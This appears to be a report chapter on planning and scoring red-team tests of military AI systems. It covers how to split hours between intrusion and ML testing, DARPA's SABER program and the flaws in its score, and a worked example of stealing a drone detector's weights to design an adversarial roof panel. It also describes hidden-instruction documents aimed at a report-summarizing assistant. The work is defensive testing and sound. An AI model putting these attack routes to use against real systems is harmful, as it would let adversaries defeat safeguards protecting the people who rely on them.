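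The curves also leave out preparation time. ML specialists may need 60 hours to get the detector running and build a simulation before they can test anything. The best split then gives them 214 hours, more than before, but only 154 of those go to testing. The team makes 6.5 findings, still more than with intrusion alone. If the specialists got only 60 hours, they would spend all of it on preparation and find nothing.

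### Estimating the curves from past tests

A team can estimate such curves if it records when each serious finding came and how many hours each kind of testing had taken by then. Two counts are enough for a rough fit. If a test of $T$ hours produced $a$ findings in its first half and $b$ in its second, then

$$K = \frac{a}{1 - b/a}, \qquad \tau = \frac{T}{2\ln(a/b)}$$

where $K$ is the estimated number of weaknesses and $\tau$ replaces the 200 or 150 in the curves above. Suppose a 400-hour intrusion test produced four serious findings in its first half and one in its second. The fit gives 5.3 weaknesses. With two findings in the second half it gives 8, and with three it gives 16. One lucky afternoon could change the estimate that much.

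The split is less sensitive than the estimate. If the example's curves are true, a planner who trusted the first of these fits would give intrusion 290 hours instead of 320, and one who trusted the second would give it 361. Either mistake loses less than a tenth of a finding. Even the estimate of 16 weaknesses, which leads to 429 hours, loses less than half a finding.

A biased record does more damage. If earlier teams had no ML specialist, the records will contain no ML findings, the fitted curve will be flat, and the calculation will assign no hours to ML tests. The next test will then find no ML flaws either, which will seem to confirm the estimate. A team can avoid this by using results from other organizations that tested similar systems, or by reserving some hours for ML tests regardless of the records.

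Past curves also go out of date. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that quick changes to AI systems make it harder to generalize from particular tests. Testers' capabilities change too. AI models can now take over a hardened practice network in hours, so a curve from 2024 probably understates how much an intrusion tester can find in a day.

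The calculation also treats the two kinds of testing as separate, but one can help the other. An intrusion tester who copies the detector's weights may save the specialists weeks, and one stolen login token may expose several weaknesses. The team could therefore leave 50 hours unassigned and compare the two sides partway through. If one side has found nothing new for a long time while the other keeps making progress, the side making progress should get the spare hours.

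### A detector and an assistant

The first case is the drone's detector, whose training system is on a segregated network. If testers spent 300 hours on this network last spring and the contractor fixed everything they found, only 1.3 of the six intrusion weaknesses would remain on the example's curve, and the red team would need about 150 hours to find the next one. If the ML curve stayed the same, the best split would then be 192 hours for intrusion tests and 308 for ML tests.

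The second system is a language-model assistant that runs on a headquarters' office network and summarizes incoming reports. Suppose the network was last assessed before the assistant was connected to staff email and files, so the original intrusion curve still applies. Hidden instructions may well be the greatest danger to this assistant, but they are quick to test because a tester can write a hostile document in minutes and have software try hundreds of variations. Suppose ML tests could find five serious weaknesses and the 150 in their curve falls to 60. The best split is then 337 hours for intrusion and 163 for ML tests, which is enough to find 4.7 of the five.

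In round numbers, the two plans might look like this:

| System | Intrusion testing | ML testing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, segregated network | 190 hours: imported packages, public models and labels (80); the path from the build system to the aircraft (80); repairs since the last assessment (30) | 310 hours: panels, nets and decoys filmed from the air (170); retraining on marked footage (80); altered models in acceptance tests (60) |
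| Assistant, office network | 340 hours: software that links the assistant to email, files and the model (140); accounts and login tokens (120); what the assistant may open, send and change (80) | 160 hours: documents that make it omit or distort facts (90); documents that make it leak data or take unwanted actions (70) |

The splits differ for two main reasons. First, the detector's network was recently assessed and gives outsiders few ways in, so its intrusion testers concentrate on what people carry across the air gap. Second, testing the detector often requires a printed panel, a vehicle and an aircraft, while testing the assistant requires a text file. Flight dates may matter more than hours, because if the aircraft is available only in the sixth week, the specialists have to finish their panels by then.

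For the assistant, the red team spends more time on omissions than on leaks because someone has to compare each summary with the original reports, whereas a log can show that a file went to the wrong address. Language models don't always respond the same way twice, so one success or failure proves little. Bullwinkel and colleagues use automation partly to estimate how often a failure occurs. Automation also makes it easier to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

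The assistant's 160 hours are better treated as a minimum, since official testers may test it less. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) calls for measuring how well AI models resist adversarial inputs. It covers detectors like the drone's but excludes generative AI, and therefore the assistant, until test procedures mature.

All these curves are invented, and a planner with better information may get a different answer. For example, if the office network had also received a 300-hour assessment after the assistant was introduced, the split would be 268 and 232 hours.

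### Common errors

Teams tend to test what their staff know. In a review used by Sinha and colleagues, all 99 papers on AI red teams described an attack on an AI component, while none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams did. None of the AI papers reported scanning for vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. Published papers aren't a fair sample of what red teams do, since researchers write about what is new in their own field. Still, such a complete division probably reflects the testers' training more than the needs of the systems.

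Hiring from the AI field doesn't necessarily solve this. Many people there use "red teaming" to mean writing clever prompts. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that this leaves out every system that isn't a language model. Such a hire could test the assistant but might not know how to hide a tank. A planner can guard against this by assigning hours to tasks before assigning people. Any task that nobody on the team can do then shows up as a gap to fill, whereas a plan built around the available staff would omit it.

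Another mistake is to count techniques. A team may report that it tried 60 techniques from a published catalog, but 40 of them could be variations on one hidden instruction, all testing the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that AI red teams care more about small gains in an attack's success rate than about what the attack would do. According to Allahbakhsh and colleagues, a report that a model did something undesirable must also show how an attacker caused it and why it defeats the system's purpose. Instead of counting techniques, a planner could ask how far the team got along each route to the missed tank.

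Repeating an earlier cyber assessment may be the most wasteful error. The Department of War tells testers to consider earlier cyber test results when choosing tactics. In the detector example, a team that ignored last spring's assessment and spent all 500 hours on intrusion would make about 1.2 serious findings, compared with 3.4 under the best split.

The red team should still read the old report critically, because the network may have changed and the earlier testers may never have tried to relabel images from an ordinary user's account. The report's list of attempted attacks is therefore more useful than its findings.

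## Running a combined test and scoring it

After dividing its hours, a red team still needs rules for the test, such as how much help the owner gives and what counts as success. The Pentagon set such rules for cybersecurity years ago. Its rules for AI are newer and less detailed, so a planner has to borrow from both.

### The six cyber phases and their replacement

When Bastian briefed bidders in March 2025, the slides compared AI testing with the six phases in the Pentagon's 2020 guidebook on cybersecurity testing:

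1. *Understand cybersecurity requirements.* Testers work out what the system has to withstand.
2. *Characterize the attack surface.* They list the ways an attacker could get in.
3. *Cooperative vulnerability identification.* They look for weaknesses together with the developers, who can still fix them cheaply.
4. *Adversarial developmental testing.* They attack the system as an enemy would while it is still in development.
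5. *Cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment.* Operational testers examine the system with its owner's help.
6. *Adversarial assessment.* A red team attacks the system in realistic use, and testers measure the effect on the mission.

The slides listed weaker AI equivalents for the first three phases and none for the last three. Testers of AI could "conceptualize" requirements and attack surfaces and look for vulnerabilities in isolation. Bastian concluded that operational red teaming of AI did not exist.

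DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, had already announced that new guidance would retire the six phases, and the guidebook appeared in June 2025. Standard (2025), in *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience*, summed up the change for testers as "no more six phases". Testers now plan, prepare, execute, evaluate and report, then repeat the cycle as developers fix the problems found. The Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* lists what planners revisit in each cycle, including current threat assessments and earlier test results.

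The cyber testing manual that the Department of War issued in February 2026 follows the same cycle. It still distinguishes cooperative from adversarial work and does not replace operational tests. The old phases therefore remain a useful checklist, but a test plan that cites them as current policy is out of date.

Bastian's claim about AI was also a little too sweeping. The Department of Defense had issued its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems in December 2024, and its guidebook on developmental testing followed in February 2025. But a red team also needs tools, trained people and somewhere to practice, and Bastian's slides list gaps in all three.

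The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) has since filled part of the gap. It matches threats at each stage of an AI system's life with security controls, and it relies heavily on ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI from the research organization MITRE. A red team can use the guide to list what a system's owner should have protected. But each part of the department decides which measures to adopt, and the guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation. It also sets no performance standards, so a team can't use it to decide how many tanks a system can miss and still pass.

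In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered the Department of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security and to set security requirements for companies that supply AI, but neither is a test procedure. As late as May 2026, the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* web page described assessment methods and tools as "still emerging".

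### SABER's team and exercises

SABER is DARPA's attempt to build the missing red team, with specialists in adversarial AI, cyber intrusion, electronic warfare and physical attacks such as printed patterns. DARPA told bidders that a group with only cyber skills could compete, because the agency would combine the winners into one team.

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". SABER's exercises therefore include a working model-retraining pipeline that the red team may attack.

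Under DARPA's solicitation, contractors develop the attack tools, and one contractor combines them into a single kit. Other research groups provide existing vehicles and drones as targets. A government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates the results. This is a weakness because the team scores its own attacks.

The program lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month exercises. Each has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain to a goal. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or a strike.

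The two targets are difficult in different ways. The ground vehicle takes fairly predictable paths, so the team can guess where to put a pattern, but it will probably carry radar, satellite navigation and laser sensors as well as ordinary and thermal cameras. The drone will probably carry only the two kinds of camera, but it can approach from any direction. DARPA told bidders to plan for several sensors, so an attack that fools one camera may achieve nothing.

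Both exercises focus on AI that interprets sensor data. The program does not cover an assistant that summarizes reports at a headquarters, so its owner will need to find another model test.

The government red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment of each exercise, to set a baseline, and adds the contractors' tools later. DARPA wants to know whether the new tools make a team more effective. But the team will get to know the target over nine months, so some of any improvement may come from practice. A second team that used only the existing tools in the ninth month would help separate the two causes, but the published plan doesn't include one.

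### What the team may attack

According to the solicitation, the red team gets no access in advance, which means no database credentials, sensor backdoors or model weights. But in its answers to bidders, DARPA says it will vary how much information the team gets from one experiment to the next, from white-box to hidden-box access, to find out how much difference it makes. Presumably the team will have to break in for some experiments, and the organizers will hand over information for others.

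DARPA allows any method of gaining access, but an intrusion counts only if it affects the AI. A tester who gets administrator rights on the vehicle's computer and stops there has not produced a result.

The defenders' command-and-control nodes are off limits, but the team may try to affect the AI by attacking communication links within the target system, such as the feed from a drone's camera to its detector.

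These limits make sense for a research program, whose exercises could otherwise easily turn into ordinary cyber tests, but less sense for an owner who wants to know the easiest way to defeat a system. If an enemy could stop the vehicle in an hour through its command link, the owner should hear about it before paying for a more robust model. A red team that borrows SABER's rules should still report such findings separately.

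### Contracts and missing results

DARPA had planned to start SABER in November 2025, but it dated the first known contracts February 1, 2026. DARPA's award notices value BAE Systems' contract at $3,888,370 and Lockheed Martin's at $4,699,075. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. There may be others, since Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that more could follow.

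According to the BAE notice, DARPA agreed to reimburse costs instead of fixing a price because there was little or no historical data for estimating the effort. The wording may be partly routine, but a planner who struggles to predict how many hours such a test will take faces the same problem DARPA did.

If the 24 months began in February 2026, the first exercise started in June and will end in February 2027. Three of its four experiments would have taken place by early December 2026. There appear to be no published results from them. Their absence is weak evidence of how the attacks went, because participants need a security clearance to attend the exercises and DARPA's approval to publish.

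### How the score works

DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with the score

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the share of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack, $T$ the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and $C$ its cost. DARPA scales time and cost to run from 0 to 1. The three weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and show how much each part matters. Attackers want all three quantities to be low, so a better attack has a higher $R$.

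Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 60 percent of normal and uses 50 percent of the maximum time and 40 percent of the maximum cost. With equal weights, the average of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 is 0.5, so $R = 2.0$. If the team later lowers the first two values to 0.4 as well, $R$ rises to 2.5, a gain of 25 percent. DARPA's targets are gains over the baseline of 10 percent by the third month, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth. The team would meet the 20 percent target but not the 40 percent target, which requires an $R$ of 2.8.

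The attack could also score 2.8 without slowing the vehicle any further. With $P$ still at 0.6, a time of 0.25 and a cost of 0.22 would be enough. A faster, cheaper attack is more dangerous, but someone who sees only the score might think it now does more damage.

The formula also rewards doing nothing. An attack that never takes place leaves $P$ at 1 but needs no time or money, so with equal weights

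$$R = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + 0 + 0} = 3.0$$

Doing nothing outscores both real attacks in the example. DARPA's published rules set no minimum effect, though the agency can change the weights for each exercise. With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost, doing nothing scores 1.25 and the first attack scores 1.75. A planner who uses the formula should weight performance heavily or refuse to score attacks below a minimum effect.

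DARPA intended the score to show trade-offs rather than pick a single winner, which is a good reason to report $P$, $T$ and $C$ alongside it. Bastian's slides also call $1/R$ a proxy for operational security risk. Readers could easily get this backward, because $1/R$ falls as attacks improve, so a low value means high risk.

The score doesn't reflect whether the defenders noticed the attack, although DARPA plans to experiment with stealth. The Department of War's cyber manual tells testers to check whether a system can detect an attack and recover from it. The drone team should record both, because a detector that misses tanks for an afternoon is a smaller problem than one that misses them until the next scheduled retraining.

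### Two meanings of N

Bastian's slides calculate $P$ as $N/B$, where $B$ is the target's performance without an attack. The text describes $N$ as performance under attack, but a table for the drone exercise gives it as the mission failure rate. The two definitions agree for the ground vehicle, because $N$ is the average speed under attack in both places.

The choice can reverse the ranking of attacks on the drone. Suppose the drone normally completes 80 percent of its missions. One attack reduces this to 20 percent and another has no effect. Both attacks have a time of 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, and the weights are equal.

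| Attack | Missions completed | $P$ and $R$ if $N$ is performance | $P$ and $R$ if $N$ is the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 0.25 and 2.6 | 1.00 and 1.6 |
| No effect | 80% | 1.00 and 1.6 | 0.25 and 2.6 |

The solicitation defines $P$ as performance under attack divided by performance without it, and requires a number between 0 and 1. Calculating $P$ from the failure rate instead gives the useless attack the score that the strong one deserves, and an attack that made every mission fail would have a $P$ of 1.25. The table on the slides was probably a mistake, but anyone who copied it into a spreadsheet would reward the wrong attacks.

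### One test from entry to a missed tank

The drone team has eight weeks to try to cause the failure it chose during planning, in which a tank stays in clear view for ten seconds and the detector reports no vehicle. The numbers in this example are invented.

In the first week, the team flies the drone past a bare tank 20 times, and the detector finds the tank 18 times. The team also chooses its attack routes. Standard illustrates one method with an imaginary emergency-vehicle system. Testers rate each route from 1 to 5 on two scales, technical feasibility and the adversary's skill. A USB port that the owner has disabled and filled with epoxy gets a 1 for feasibility, even though adversaries are good at attacking such ports. Both vendors' supply systems get a 5 on both scales. Using this method, the drone team gives low priority to remote attacks on the segregated network and looks for places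 where the model leaves that network.

On day 12, the intrusion testers get into the maintenance base laptop that holds the packaged model before it goes onto the aircraft, and they copy the file. They also want to replace it with an altered one, but doing this on the real laptop could put a bad model on an operational drone. *AI Integrity* (2026), a proposal for government red-team exercises at AI companies, recommends attacking models on dedicated test equipment such as a replica training pipeline. The team therefore tries the swap on a spare drone computer, which rejects the altered file because its signature doesn't match.

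The team has the weights from the break-in but still has to hide a tank. One machine-learning specialist uses the weights to compute a pattern for a roof panel. A second, who hasn't seen them, designs another pattern with a substitute model, so that the team can measure how much the theft helped. The physical specialist prints both patterns on material that resists glare. The drone also has a thermal camera, which a printed pattern won't fool, so the electronic-warfare specialist sets up an infrared source to interfere with it.

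In the seventh week, the team flies 20 times under each condition:

| Condition | Flights on which the drone found the tank | $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bare tank | 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| Plain panel | 17 of 20 | 0.94 |
| Panel designed without the weights | 14 of 20 | 0.78 |
| Panel designed with the stolen weights | 10 of 20 | 0.56 |
| Infrared interference only | 16 of 20 | 0.89 |
| Interference and the panel from the stolen weights | 5 of 20 | 0.28 |

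The full sequence works, since a fall from 18 to 5 is far too large to be chance. No single specialist produced the fall. The weights the intruders obtained hid nothing by themselves, and the infrared source did little until the team added a panel.

The benefit of the theft is much less certain. The drone found the tank four fewer times with the panel made from the stolen weights than with the other panel, and chance could easily produce that gap in 20 flights. The team would need about 90 flights under each condition to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a real difference between 70 and 50 percent. SABER's week-long experiments may have the same problem, since a few lucky runs can produce a 10 percent gain in $R$.

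The choice of weights determines which attack scores higher. Suppose the panel designed without the stolen model took a time of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, while the full sequence took 0.8 and 0.7:

| Weights for $P$, $T$, $C$ | Panel designed without the weights | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $R$ = 2.2 | $R$ = 1.7 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | $R$ = 1.5 | $R$ = 2.7 |

With equal weights, an attack that hides the tank on six of 20 flights scores higher than one that hides it on 15. An enemy who needs to hide a hundred tanks cheaply might agree with that ranking, but an enemy with one air-defense launcher wouldn't. The owner should choose the weights before the flights, with a particular enemy in mind.

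### When the team can't get in

If the intrusion testers had never reached the laptop, a strict rule against granting access would have ended this part of the test, and the owner wouldn't have learned how well a panel works for an enemy who has the weights. Granting access on the first day avoids this, but then nobody finds out how hard access is to get.

A reasonable compromise is to give the testers 15 days to obtain the weights. If they fail, the owner hands the weights over and the team marks every later result as depending on granted access. Under the Department of War's manual, testers may also do cooperative and adversarial work in the same event but should keep the two from interfering with each other. Here, that means the people still trying to break in shouldn't see anything the owner has given to the model specialists.

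Results from granted access need adjusting before they can stand for the real risk. In the example, the panel from the stolen weights hid the tank on 50 percent of flights and the other panel on 30 percent. An enemy who fails to steal the weights can still use the weaker panel. If the enemy has a one-in-five chance of stealing them, the overall chance of hiding the tank is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.34$$

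Reporting only the 50 percent would overstate the risk, and counting the failed break-in as a failed attack would leave out the weaker panel. The one-in-five figure has to be a judgment because a test usually gives the team only one real attempt at a network, so it's better to show the result for a range of values. Even if the theft were certain to succeed, the risk would be no higher than 50 percent.

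Giving the red team access from the start makes sense when the enemy is likely to have it anyway, for example from a captured drone. If the drone stores its weights unencrypted, making the team spend three weeks looking for them would waste time. Giving access also makes sense if another team has just tested the network and its report is still reliable.

Stopping the test at network entry is the opposite mistake. The testers who reached the laptop could have reported that they had compromised the detector, but that would have been wrong because the signature check blocked their altered file. The owner still needs to secure the laptop, and the report should include the access the testers gained. But it shouldn't list that access as a way to make the detector miss tanks until somebody has shown that it works.

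An attack on the model is harder to judge when it requires access the testers couldn't get. Suppose the panel designed without the weights had done no better than a plain one, and the intruders had failed to get the weights. The team would then have a pattern that works only for an enemy with the weights. It should report that, along with how long the testers tried and which routes they used, because three weeks of failure by a small team doesn't show that an intelligence service would fail in two years.

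Protecting the weights is probably a better first step for such a finding than retraining the detector to resist the pattern. The owner can encrypt them on the aircraft and keep a different model ready in case an enemy captures a drone. If the attack instead depends on changing individual pixels inside a sealed camera during flight, the team can record it and spend its remaining days on other work.
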